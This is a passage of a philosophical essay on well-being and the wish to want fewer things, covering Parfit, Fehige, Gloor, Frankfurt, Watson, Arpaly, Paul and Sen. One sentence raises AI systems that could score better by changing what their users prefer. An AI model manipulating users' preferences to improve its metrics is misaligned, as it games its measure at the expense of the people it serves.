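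The rules also differ over desires that A already satisfies. If she loses one of those nine desires, her net count drops to 7 and her share drops slightly, to 8/9 (about 0.89), but she still has one frustration.

Scoring people by the share of their desires that are satisfied might appeal to anyone who wants to praise the simple life, because a person's score rises when she gives up a desire she can't satisfy. The weakness of this measure is that her score also rises when she gains trivial desires. Someone with one satisfied desire and one frustrated desire scores 0.5. If she gains eight new desires for things she already has, such as a front door and shoes, her score rises to 0.9, though her old disappointment is as bad as ever.

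Real desires also differ in strength, and it is often unclear where one ends and another begins. Wanting warm, waterproof boots could be one desire or two. Parfit's version of the net count gives each desire a number that depends on its intensity, so it matters less how we divide them.

### James's fraction

The share has a famous ancestor. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American philosopher and psychologist William James wrote:

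Self-esteem = Success / Pretensions

Pretensions here are the things a person sets out to be or do. James pointed out that the fraction grows if the bottom number shrinks or the top number grows, and he thought that people find it as great a relief to give up a pretension as to fulfil it. James had staked everything on being a psychologist, so it mortified him when others knew more psychology, but he was content to know no Greek.

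James was explaining how people feel about themselves, and someone can have high self-esteem while much else in their life goes badly. He also had doubts about the people who rely most on lowering their aspirations. The Stoics gave up in advance whatever lay outside their power, and James thought that only narrow and unsympathetic people could maintain that attitude all the time.

When William James turned to ethics, he took a view that fits poorly with his fraction for self-esteem, success divided by pretensions. In a passage that Fehige and Wessels print at the front of their collection, he asks why any demand, however slight, should not be satisfied for its own sake. He thinks the only possible reason not to satisfy it is that another creature demands the opposite. This gives us a reason to meet the demands people have, but not to talk them out of making any.

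### Parfit's addict

A does better than B by the net count because she wants more things and gets most of them. Parfit's best-known objection to this count uses a story about a drug.

Someone who knows that you accept the net count tells you he is about to make your life go better. He injects you with an addictive drug. From now on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He tells you not to worry, because he will give you all the drug you need. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

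You would probably turn this offer down, and if the man with the syringe went ahead anyway, you would probably always regret the addiction. But your regret might be mild. You might dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and find it a nuisance to carry the drug around. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each morning's desire has a strength of 20 and your daily wish to be free of the addiction has a strength of 5. By the net count, each day adds 20 and subtracts 5, so after a year the man has made you 5,475 points better off. Parfit finds this implausible. He thinks having and fulfilling these desires does you no good at all.

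A defender of the net count could reply that the morning urge is a bare compulsion, and that a desire should count only if its object attracts the person. This might answer the drug example, but not the boots example, because the boots do attract the shopper.

Another repair is to ignore any desire that the person would prefer not to have. This would deal with the examples of the drug and the boots, but Parfit rejects it because of what it implies about pain. On his view, an experience is painful because we want not to be having it. Someone in agony intensely wants not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have this desire, since without it she would not be in agony. If we ignored the desire, we would have to say that being in agony can't be bad for her. Someone who thinks pain is bad whatever we want could reject Parfit's account of pain and still accept the repair. But the argument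 does show that wanting to be rid of a desire is not enough to make that desire count for nothing.

Parfit's solution is to count only global desires, which are about your life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become addicted, and once addicted you would prefer to stop. Your particular desires for the drug each morning are not counted, because you already considered them in forming the global preference.

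Parfit supports this with a choice between two lives. One lasts fifty years and is extremely good, full of happiness, achievement and love. The other goes on indefinitely but is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up satisfied desires, the second life will eventually overtake the first. Parfit does not believe the second life would be better, and expects he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he had. As Heathwood notes, a person may prefer a life that contains less preference satisfaction.

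The shopper may be such a person. She satisfies most of her desires for boots, and on any given night they may be stronger than her wish to stop shopping. By the net count, a year of purchases could easily outweigh that wish. If only global desires count, only the wish matters, provided it is a considered view about how she wants to live and not a passing reaction to a credit card bill.

### Would a Stoic or a monk agree?

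Parfit's theory of global desires fits traditions that train people to want less, but not as closely as it first appears to. It seems to suit them because a novice who enters a monastery has made a choice about his whole life, and on this theory his hunger on a particular afternoon doesn't count against that choice.

Epictetus would reject the global theory's explanation of why the training is good. If global desires determine what is good for people, choosing well is good for a Stoic because he wants to choose well, whereas Epictetus thinks a person should want to choose well because it is good. Parfit draws the same contrast using deception. On a desire theory, being deceived is bad for people because they don't want it, but on what he calls an objective-list theory, they don't want it because it is bad for them. Suppose one of Epictetus's pupils thought carefully about his whole life and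 still preferred to be rich. On the global theory, wealth would be good for him, but Epictetus would tell him he had not understood the lesson.

Monks pose a different problem, because they may come to have no strong preference about how their lives go. John the Dwarf was learning not to insist on his own will, and an *arahant* no longer desires even liberation. Parfit can still consider the preferences such a monk would have had if he had lived differently, and argues that we need to consider these in any case. In his example, a man stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party. He never regrets it, but he would not have regretted the party either, so his lack of regret doesn't show which evening was better. Parfit therefore compares the strength of the two preferences. If the man is very glad to have read *King Lear*, and would have been only mildly glad to have gone to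 the party, the evening at home was better.

Ranking lives by how strongly the people living them prefer them seems unfair to monks. A man who has given up ambition may be calmly glad that he did, while the banker he could have become would have been passionately glad of his career. The banker's life would then rank higher because the monk's training succeeded in calming his desires.

Parfit's addict is an easy case in one respect, since you would prefer to be free of the drug whether or not you took it. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, discusses a harder case that originated with the philosopher Richard Arneson. In one version, a man dreams of Olympic-level achievement in sport and will have mixed success. He could take a pill that makes him want to be competent at shuffleboard instead, which he would easily manage. By assumption, the pill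 would make him better off on every general measure of subjective well-being, including overall desire satisfaction, without deceiving him about anything. The essay points out that if subjective well-being is all that matters, taking the pill would be best for him.

Many people would see this as a loss, but it wouldn't show up in the share of desires satisfied or in a count of frustrations alone. It wouldn't show up in the net count either if he swapped each hard desire for an easy one of the same strength. Global desires don't settle whether it is a loss, because he prefers a life of sport before taking the pill and a life of shuffleboard afterwards. A friend who wanted to help would have to decide which preference to respect, and so would the designers of AI systems that can score better by changing what their users prefer.

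### Counting only frustrations

The philosopher Christoph Fehige avoids the problem of the addict without appealing to global desires. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. On this view, which he calls antifrustrationism, we have a reason to satisfy the desires people already have, because those desires would otherwise be frustrated. But "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (Fehige, quoted in *Antifrustrationism*, a Center on Long-Term Risk web page on open research questions).

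In one of Fehige's examples, somebody paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red, then gives a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Her new wish is satisfied at once, but it is hard to see what good this has done her. The drug case works in the same way. Satisfying your desire for the drug each morning does you no good, however often you do it, and your unmet wish to be free of the addiction counts against the injection. An antifrustrationist can therefore say that the man who injected you has harmed you.

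The philosopher Peter Singer explains this kind of view by comparing a desire to a debit in a ledger, which satisfaction cancels. Gaining a desire and then satisfying it leaves a person no better off, just as borrowing money and repaying it makes nobody richer. The comparison also explains why losing her tenth desire would be as good for A as satisfying it, since a debt disappears whether she pays it or the lender writes it off.

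However, some new desires seem to benefit people. If you introduce a friend to a dish or a hobby she comes to love, you have apparently done her a favour. An antifrustrationist can reply that she already wanted good food, or something to do on Sundays, and that the new interest satisfies these older desires. This is plausible if she was bored, but if she was already content, antifrustrationists have to say the hobby did her no good, however much she enjoys it.

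### Counting only cravings

In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) draws on Buddhism and Epicurus to develop a related view about experiences. On this view, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for change, and the stronger her craving, the worse the moment is. Gloor defines a craving as a consciously felt need to change something about one's current experience. It may arise because a person pictures something else, as when a smoker thinks of a cigarette, or because something is bothering them, such as an uncomfortable shoe.

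Gloor does not count every desire as a craving. Some desires come from reflecting on one's goals, such as the desire to get a degree or eat well, and these need not spoil the present moment. The shopper's resolution to stop shopping at night is probably of this kind, while her desire for boots at 11:40 p.m. is probably a craving.

Tranquilists and antifrustrationists would disagree about Parfit's deceived man. His preference not to be deceived is frustrated, so an antifrustrationist thinks his life is worse for it. Since he never finds out, he feels no craving, and his experiences are no worse by Gloor's tranquilist standard.

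Gloor's main evidence comes from introspection. In deep meditation, or when absorbed in music or work, people may feel that nothing is missing. They might not call the state intensely pleasurable, but it seems flawless to them. Gloor concludes that it is as good as intense pleasure. On this view, pleasure is still useful because it fills a person's attention and crowds out cravings.

People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, report feeling pain but are not bothered by it. If we see no reason to relieve pain that nobody wants to end, then what makes ordinary pain bad may be the craving for it to stop.

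Gloor adds that distraction can be as good as satisfaction. For example, someone at work longs to be at the beach, then enjoys a conversation with a colleague and forgets about the beach. They never got there, but this is no longer a problem for them. In another example, a person lies half asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning and learns that the most intense pleasure of their life is available nearby. To get it, they would have to walk through the cold for a minute, and by morning they would have forgotten the whole thing. Gloor thinks it would be perfectly fine to stay in bed.

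These examples show that cravings can end without being satisfied, and that a comfortable person may have no urge to pursue pleasure. A hedonist can accept both points and still say that the person in bed missed something good. Gloor concedes that facts about motivation don't settle whether happiness is valuable in itself, and that people who seldom feel strong cravings may find tranquilism less appealing.

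The Indian Buddhist philosopher Nāgārjuna compares satisfying a desire to scratching a sore, which is pleasant, though having no sore is more pleasant still. The online essay *Scratching the sore* explains that he is comparing the person's overall condition, since the scratch may well be the more intense sensation. The comparison fits the shopper, whose purchases relieve a desire that the sale emails helped to cause. It fits less well with pleasures that don't follow a desire, such as hearing an unexpected song through an open window.

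Gloor discusses a milder version of this objection. Most people would rather eat pizza than potatoes, so pizza seems to be the better experience. Gloor replies that they are comparing the two meals from outside, and that someone absorbed in a plate of potatoes, with no thought of pizza, has nothing to complain about. But Gloor also cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who suspects that many states we report as neutral are slightly unpleasant ones we have learned to put up with. If so, moments without craving are rarer than they seem, and someone who says she is content with potatoes may not be.

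### As good as not existing?

If satisfied desires add nothing, a person who gets everything she wants is no better off than someone who has no desires or who never existed. A life with even one frustrated desire is worse than no life. Person A, who satisfies nine desires out of ten, would score minus one, which is below the zero for someone never born. Tranquilism has a similar consequence. Dreamless sleep involves no cravings, and Gloor accepts that unconsciousness and non-existence are therefore among the best states.

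Many philosophers consider this enough to reject both views. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists eight critiques of antifrustrationism alone, by Gustaf Arrhenius, Nils Holtug and others. The net count avoids the problem because every satisfied desire adds to the value of a life. The share of desires satisfied is undefined for a person with no desires, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

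Antifrustrationists can reply that their view doesn't make killing harmless, because most people want to go on living and have plans that death would frustrate. This reply is weaker for people without plans. A carefree teenager who never thinks about next year seems to lose as much by dying as one who has chosen a university, although death frustrates fewer of the carefree teenager's desires.

Gloor replies that tranquilism is only about the value of experiences, one moment at a time. It can be part of a larger moral view on which people's goals also matter, including their goal of staying alive, and these goals can outweigh the absence of cravings. Gloor applies the same reply to the great moments of a life, such as holding a newborn child. Gloor thinks that much of their appeal comes from what they mean to a person over many years, and that they would lose a good part of that appeal if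 they rested on false memories. This makes tranquilism easier to accept, but another theory is still needed to explain why achieving a goal is good for someone, which is what desire-satisfaction theorists were trying to explain.

Another defence goes back to Epicurus, who argued that death is nothing to us because it is absent while we exist and we no longer exist once it comes. Critics answer that death deprives people of good experiences. Gloor points out that this answer assumes such experiences have positive value. If no experience can be better than one free of craving, the dead are not deprived of anything. The defence is consistent, but it will mainly persuade people who already accept tranquilism.

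Gloor also suggests that these ideas seem strange partly because of our upbringing, since hundreds of millions of people have grown up with Buddhist or Hindu views on the absence of desire. But the Buddha counted craving for non-existence among the causes of suffering, so those traditions don't simply support Gloor's conclusion about non-existence.

### Pleasure and objective goods

Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one, so the number of desires a person has doesn't matter in itself. Someone who wants little has a good life if she enjoys it, and B could be happier or less happy than A. Losing a desire can also make someone more or less happy. The shopper might have calmer evenings if she stopped wanting boots, but a man who loses his appetite also loses the pleasure of dinner.

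Parfit describes a version of hedonism that is closer to the desire theory. He finds no feeling common to quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy, so he suggests that what pleasures share is that we want them while we are having them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, so on this version of hedonism, thinking in torment was better for him. Contentment therefore can't mean wanting nothing, since a contented person has to want the experience she is having.

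On objective-list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, moral goodness, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. The Stoics in effect had a list with one item, virtue. A contented person who wants little may have many of Parfit's goods, as a wise and kind monk might, or hardly any. John Rawls imagined a man who wants only to spend his life counting the blades of grass in various lawns, and Parfit supposes that this man could have done important work in mathematics. An objective-list theorist can say that he has wasted his life even if he satisfies every desire he has.

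Parfit ends by considering a combination of these views, on which it is best for a person to have something worthwhile and to want it. On that view, a scholar who keeps her knowledge but stops caring about it has lost part of what made it good for her.

### When can a benefactor succeed by removing desires?

A benefactor, whether a friend, a doctor or a piece of software, can seldom remove only the frustrated desires. Suppose A has ten desires, nine of them satisfied, and that four of the ten, including the frustrated one, are for things in online shops. If a benefactor ends her interest in shopping, she is left with six desires, all satisfied. Her net count of satisfied minus frustrated desires falls from 8 to 6, so he has harmed her by that measure. But he has helped her if the measure is the share of her desires that are satisfied, which rises from 0.9 to 1, or the number that are frustrated,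 which falls from 1 to 0.

Removing a group of equally strong desires improves a person's net count of satisfied over frustrated desires only if more of the group were frustrated than satisfied. It raises the share of her desires that are satisfied if she was satisfying a smaller proportion of that group than of her desires as a whole. A satisfied three-quarters of her shopping desires and nine-tenths of all her desires, so removing the shopping desires raises her share. Removing a group reduces the number of frustrated desires if even one of the group was frustrated. A benefactor who considered only that number could do as well by removing all of A's desires as by satisfying them all.

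A's desires about her own desires put some limit on which desires a benefactor can remove without frustrating her. If she wants to go on caring about her friends, removing that care frustrates her second-order desire. He could avoid that frustration by removing the second-order desire too, unless her past desires still count. Parfit argues that they can. On this view, a man who wanted to be a good parent has had a worse life if his mistakes ruin his children's lives, even if this happens after he dies. Anyone who judges a benefactor by frustrations alone therefore needs to include the desires A had before he intervened.

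If global desires are what matter, a benefactor may remove a desire that the person prefers to live without, but should leave alone one she prefers to keep. A tranquilist would let him remove any craving, whether or not she asked, unless her goals gave him a reason not to. A hedonist would ask whether she will be happier, and an objective-list theorist would ask what she will lose. Parfit includes being manipulated among his examples of things that may be bad for people, so a benefactor who tricked her out of a desire could harm her even if she was content afterwards.

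Most of these views would support helping the shopper lose her nightly desire for boots. She would prefer a life without it, she would probably be happier, and she would not lose any knowledge or friendship. The main exception is the net count, because she usually gets the boots she wants, but the drug case is a good reason not to rely on it here. It is harder to judge a woman with what philosophers call adaptive preferences, who wants little because she has never had the chance of more. She may satisfy every desire she has, and she would then rank level with B whether we measure the share of desires satisfied or count only the frustrated ones.

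## When does a wish to want less deserve to be followed?

Most theories of well-being support helping the shopper lose her desire for boots, partly because she wants to lose it. This gives one of her desires authority over another, even though the desire for boots may be much stronger at 11:40 p.m. Philosophers disagree about where that authority comes from, and some doubt that it exists. The disagreement matters in practice because people also wish to want less when they are ill, when they have given up hope, or when someone richer has told them to.

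### Three addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, uses "will" to mean only the desire that actually moves someone to act. A person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will. Not all second-order desires meet this condition. Frankfurt's doctor, for example, wants to feel an addict's craving but not to act on it. The shopper has a second-order volition if she wants her desire to save money to determine what she does tonight.

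Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and small children are wantons, and some adults may be too. A wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

Frankfurt compares three men who have the same physical addiction and will all take the drug. The unwilling addict sides with his desire to refrain, so he can sensibly say that he takes the drug against his will. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he has no stake in which one wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and would try to revive his desire for the drug if it began to fade. Frankfurt thinks this man takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not have resisted it.

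Someone who recorded only the three men's doses couldn't tell them apart. Yet a friend who hid the drug would help the unwilling addict do what he wants and frustrate the willing one.

Frankfurt says a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. The shopper's wish to want less may come from months of thought about how she wants to live, or from one unkind remark her sister made about her wardrobe.

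### One more desire in the fight

Watson (1975) objects in *Free Agency* that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. If the shopper wants boots, wants to save money, and also wants the desire to save to prevail, she now has three desires instead of two. Adding the third doesn't explain why it should settle the conflict between the others. She might even be a wanton about her second-order desires, and not care which of them prevails.

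A person could appeal to a third-order desire and then a fourth, but the same problem arises at each level. Frankfurt anticipated this and answered that she can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire, so that no further question remains. Watson finds this arbitrary if it only means that she refuses to go any higher. If it means more, her commitment gives the desire its special status, whether or not a higher-order desire supports it.

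Watson distinguishes desiring a thing from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees no value in doing so. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would, when calm and honest with herself, present as part of a good and defensible life. Watson thinks people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, and only then care which of their desires they act on. The shopper might decide that drawing is a better way to spend her evenings, and for that reason wish to be rid of her desire for boots. On this account, her wish has authority because it rests on that judgement.

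Watson describes two men who give up sex. One has decided that a celibate life will be the most fulfilling for him, but he sees some value in sex and counts giving it up as a loss. The other believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil, so he doesn't think he is losing anything. Both sincerely wish to be free of the desire. If they applied to join a monastery, an abbot who wanted to know whether they had weighed the choice could ask each man what he expected to miss.

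It can be hard to identify someone's values from what they say. Watson notes that a desire can colour a person's judgement for as long as it lasts. The shopper may sincerely think at 11:40 p.m. that the boots are a sensible purchase, but be unable to see why at breakfast. Upbringing can mislead people too. Someone whose parents taught her that divorce is wicked may keep saying so after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. Watson treats her aversion to divorce as a desire, even though she expresses it as a value. People can learn to disapprove of their own appetites in the same way.

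### Frankfurt's later replies

In a later essay, Frankfurt compared identifying with a desire to checking a sum. Holton (2009) explains the comparison in *Identification*, lecture notes for an MIT course. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking his answer forever, but at some point he reasonably decides that he has checked enough. His decision isn't arbitrary, because he expects further checks to give the same answer. The shopper might likewise decide, after enough thought, that she is on the side of saving, and her desire for boots then becomes an "outlaw".

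Holton doubts that such decisions always make a person consistent. Someone might choose drawing over shopping, shopping over sleep, and sleep over drawing, and which desire she outlawed would depend on which pair she happened to consider first. Frankfurt himself came to think that nobody can end ambivalence by an act of will. If so, the shopper can't become wholehearted about saving just by deciding to.

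In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) treats identification as more ordinary. People identify with a desire when they accept it as their own, whether gladly or with weary resignation, and they usually do so without noticing. If they refuse to accept a desire, it gives them no reason to act, however strong it is. Frankfurt imagines feeling a sudden impulse to kill a son he loves. The impulse would give him no reason to shoot, not even a weak one outweighed by his love, and he would only have to decide what to do about the impulse.

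Watson agrees that a desire does not necessarily give anyone a reason to satisfy it, but adds that an unsatisfied desire can be distressing. The distress is a reason to get rid of the desire, either by satisfying it or by some other means, such as a cold shower. If the only reason to buy the boots is relief, an evening of drawing that took the shopper's mind off them would work just as well.

Frankfurt also distinguishes wanting something from caring about it. A person may feel like flicking away a crumb and not mind if the urge passes. If she cares about something, she wants to go on wanting it, and she will try to revive the desire if it starts to fade. Someone who wants to want less can ask herself which of her desires she would try to revive. The shopper might find that she would let her desire for boots fade without regret, but would try to revive her interest in clothes, which she shares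 with her mother.

These replies help explain when a wish is a person's own, but a wish can be her own and still be foolish. Frankfurt thinks that things are important to people only because of what they actually care about, so he has little to say against a wholehearted miser. Wholeheartedness is also probably not always healthy. A novice who feels no pull towards the family he is leaving may not have understood what he is giving up.

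### When the impulse is better than the ideal

Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that a person's considered ideals can be worse than the impulses they condemn. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape slavery although he believes he ought to turn Jim in. Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, explains that on Arpaly's reading Huck responds to Jim as a person like himself. Huck can't put this into words, but Arpaly holds that he deserves praise because he acts for the reason that makes his action right. Suppose Huck had asked a friend to help him stop feeling sorry for runaway slaves. His request would have expressed a sincere second-order desire, in line with his best judgement, but a good friend would have refused.

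In another, less dramatic example from Arpaly, a woman leaves her doctoral programme in chemistry and thinks she is probably being weak-willed. But she has long noticed that chemistry doesn't suit her, though she has never spelled this out to herself, and she is acting more rationally than she thinks. *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post that defends Arpaly, makes the general point that people can be wrong about what it would be rational for them to do, as they can about anything else.

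Some philosophers resist these examples. *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?*, a commentary on Arpaly's book, objects that she confuses unreflective goodness with a provisional commitment to principles. On that reading, Huck may never have been fully convinced that he ought to return Jim. Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, argues that if Huck had overcome his sympathy and handed Jim over, we would blame him, even if this went against everything he most deeply cared about. So we can't treat a person's judgements as external to them, even when their feelings are morally better than those judgements.

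Rudy-Hiller also borrows the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between accepting a norm and being in its grip. Someone who has kept kosher since childhood may suddenly realise that the rules mean nothing to her and that she followed them only from habit. A wish to want less can also come from being in the grip of a norm, and the person may find this out only when the pressure of habit or other people lifts.

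Arpaly doesn't offer this as advice, since nobody can usefully follow the instruction "act against your best judgement". Harman thinks we can still take some advice from it, namely not to assume that an inclination is irrational just because we can't explain it. Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, gives a more exact version. On one reading, rationality requires that if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it. You can meet this requirement by forming the intention or by giving up the judgement. If the shopper has resolved thirty times to stop buying clothes and never followed through, she may reasonably mistrust the resolution. Perhaps she wants to buy fewer clothes rather than none. Hinchman insists that the mistrust must be reasonable, so she can't drop the resolution simply because she has forgotten it or feels rebellious.

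This advice is dangerous for an addict, who has also failed thirty times. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what the impulse responds to. Huck's sympathy responds to Jim and would probably change if Jim turned out to be cruel. A smoker's craving depends mainly on how long ago she last smoked, whatever she learns about tobacco. Harman warns that one person who wants an important position may be unhealthily hungry for power, while another has too little self-esteem and mistakes a reasonable ambition for that hunger. If the second person asks for help to be less ambitious, she may need encouragement to apply instead.

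### A novice at the monastery door

So far, the person has had the wish and the desire it opposes at the same time. But someone who sets out to want less usually expects to become a different person, and may not be able to tell beforehand whether he will be glad of the change. For example, a man of twenty-six might have an offer from a bank and be thinking of entering a monastery instead.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people cannot make choices like the novice's in the usual way, by imagining each life and deciding which they would prefer. Some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise, as when someone tastes a new fruit. Others also change what a person values. Paul's main example is having a child, which she compares to becoming a vampire when all the vampires say they love it but no human can know what it is like. The novice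 doesn't know how thirty years of silence and early rising would feel, and the monk he may become will judge them by different values. The monks tell him they are happy, but they have already changed. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, applies the point to predictive software. A system might estimate the novice's chances of staying, but he couldn't learn from the estimate what it will mean to be the person who stays.

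Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover who they will become. This gives the novice a reason to enter the monastery, but it also gives him a similar reason to go to sea, and an abbot would be unlikely to accept curiosity as grounds for a vow. Paul's argument also matters less if the novice's reasons don't depend on how the life will feel. If he believes that God is calling him, he can decide without predicting whether he will enjoy it.

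Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), thinks people can still decide by weighing up their past, present and future selves, much as a group reaches a decision by weighing up its members. In simplified form:

Value of an option = w₁·(past self's rating) + w₂·(present self's rating) + w₃·(future self's rating)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. With invented ratings out of ten, the novice's choice might look like this:

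| Self | Entering | Staying out | Weights, present-minded | Weights, future-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past self, who dreamed of wealth | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Present self | 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Future self (monk or banker) | 9 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With the present-minded weights, entering scores 5.6 and staying out scores 6.7, so he should take the job. With the future-minded weights, entering scores 7.1 and staying out scores 6.8, so he should enter. Under Pettigrew's method, his decision therefore depends on the weights, which he still has to choose. The method also assumes that a monk's nine and a banker's seven are on the same scale. The monk's nine is partly a product of his training, and a cult that left its members equally content would score just as well unless the novice gave less weight to a self formed that way.

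Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), objects to treating such changes as a single choice. People often come to value something gradually, by working at it before they fully understand what is good about it. One of her examples is a student who takes a class in classical music because she hopes to love it. Until she does, she keeps herself awake at concerts with promises of chocolate or the thought of a good grade. She knows these are poor reasons to listen to music and expects to grow out of them. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a better reason the student can't yet grasp. She distinguishes this student from an ambitious one, who already understands the success she is after.

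Callard's account fits the novice better than the other accounts do. He may enter because he admires one old monk, or because he sleeps well in the guest house, while suspecting that these are not the real reasons to be there. His wish to want less deserves help even though he can't fully defend it, because he is still learning what he is wishing for. He is also entitled to find out that he was wrong. The sixth-century *Rule of Saint Benedict* provides for this. It tells monks to leave a newcomer knocking for four or five days. If they let him in, they read him the whole Rule after two months, again after six more and again after four more, and each time he may leave.

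Ji draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's terms for how people enter a new life. People opt when they face the choice as their own, aware of the life they are giving up. In Ji's account, they convert when others push them into new values in a way that overrides their agency, and they drift when circumstances carry them along. Benedict's delays make opting more likely. But Ji points out that these terms describe how someone enters a life, not how it turns out. A man who drifted into a monastery because his brother was there may be happy in it for fifty years.

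### Sour grapes and character planning

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox to explain adaptive preference formation, in which people stop wanting what they can't have. This is a causal process that people don't notice, driven by the pain of wanting the impossible. Elster contrasts it with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend.

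Both processes leave people wanting less, but Elster thinks the results tend to differ. Someone with sour grapes belittles what she can't have, often more than she needs to. A character planner is more likely to learn to appreciate what she can have. Elster also thinks that if a person is free both to do something and not to do it, necessity can't have shaped her desire to do it. The novice passes this test because the bank's offer is still open.

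A person who wants little because she has never had a choice may fail the test, and the economist Amartya Sen has long argued that we shouldn't take her contentment as evidence that she is well off. People in lasting hardship learn to take pleasure in small mercies to get by. Sen cites a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a terrible famine. Nearly half the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did, although the widows were in no better condition. Sen therefore wants to judge people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. This separates a monk who fasts from a beggar who starves, even if they eat equally little, because the monk is able to eat more.

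Martha Nussbaum develops this view in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for less pay than the men received, with no prospect of promotion. Jayamma didn't complain, because she accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum doesn't think that every adjustment to circumstances is bad. Most children who dream of being great singers later give up the dream, and are better off without it. She therefore needs a separate standard to identify the bad cases, and uses a list of central capabilities that no one should have to do without, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings.

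In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns against concluding that deprived people can't think for themselves. A woman who gives most of the food to her husband may be making a shrewd bargain if her safety depends on keeping him happy. Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in bad conditions, and would probably change if the person had better conditions and a chance to examine it. Finding out whether the woman's preference fits this definition requires improving her conditions and talking to her. If she still wants little once she has enough food and an income of her own, her wish has a much better claim to respect.

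Epictetus is an awkward case because he was a slave when he began to study philosophy. A slave who teaches that freedom lies in controlling one's own desires sounds much like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Isaiah Berlin made this criticism in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), where he called the Stoic retreat into the self a sublime form of sour grapes.

By Elster's standards, however, Epictetus looks more like a character planner. He trained his desires on purpose and could explain how. He went on teaching the same doctrine as a free man, when he could have pursued money or office. He also told rich young men and provincial governors that their own advantages were worth nothing, so he wasn't dismissing only the things he lacked. But we know his views only from his years of freedom, so he may have adapted his desires while enslaved and found the arguments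 later.

Even if Epictetus achieved his contentment entirely by himself, it doesn't show that slavery did him no harm. In the *Discourses*, he describes a slave who longs to be free but is no happier once he is, because he now has to find his own food. Epictetus means that legal freedom can't free people from their desires, a view that would have suited any slave-owner.

### When the wish may be a symptom

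A seventeen-year-old eats very little and says she is learning to master her appetite. A desert monk who lived on bread and water would have said much the same. She may be wholehearted, have a view of the good life, and reject her hunger as foreign to her. A test of her reasoning may not reveal anything wrong either. The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues (2003) interviewed a small group of young women with anorexia and found that most did well on a standard test of capacity to make treatment decisions, although some ranked being thin above staying alive.

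A better test is what the discipline is for and whether she can relax it. According to Cassian, Egyptian monks broke their fasts to eat with visitors because hospitality mattered more. If the girl can't eat a slice of cake at her sister's birthday without panic, she is not in control of the discipline. Starvation also affects the mind she uses to judge her fasting. In a study at the University of Minnesota in 1944 and 1945, healthy men who lived for six months on about half their usual food became withdrawn and obsessed with eating. Her opinion of her fasting after she has regained weight is therefore better evidence than her opinion now. Until then, the physical danger is reason enough not to help her eat less.

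People with religious scrupulosity, which clinicians often treat as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder, live in constant fear that they have sinned. A man with this condition may want to stop having any lustful or envious thoughts. He examines whether he consented to a thought, decides that he did not, and then doubts whether he was honest, like someone who can't stop rechecking the sum in Frankfurt's example. His own tradition may give him grounds to stop, since Evagrius held that people can't control whether such thoughts come. Ignatius of Loyola, who later founded the Jesuits, suffered from scruples in 1522 and confessed the same sins repeatedly. He refused to eat until God gave him peace. After a week his confessor, who could question the wish without questioning the faith, told him to end the fast.

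Depression can take away a person's desires without her wishing to lose them. She may then say that she wants nothing, and even that it is better to expect nothing. Unlike Gloor's contented person in a warm bed, she is usually in distress. On Frankfurt's account of caring, a pianist who is troubled that she no longer wants to play still cares about music, and it would be a mistake to help her give it up. *Rational Akrasia* imagines a new mother who judges, while temporarily depressed, that she ought to abandon her baby, but can't bring herself to do it. Her attachment to the baby is a better guide than her judgement. Depression often lifts, so a depressed person's friends have good reason to ask her to put off anything she couldn't undo. Giving away treasured possessions is a common warning sign of suicide, and a friend who sees someone suddenly do this should ask her directly about suicide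 rather than admire her detachment.

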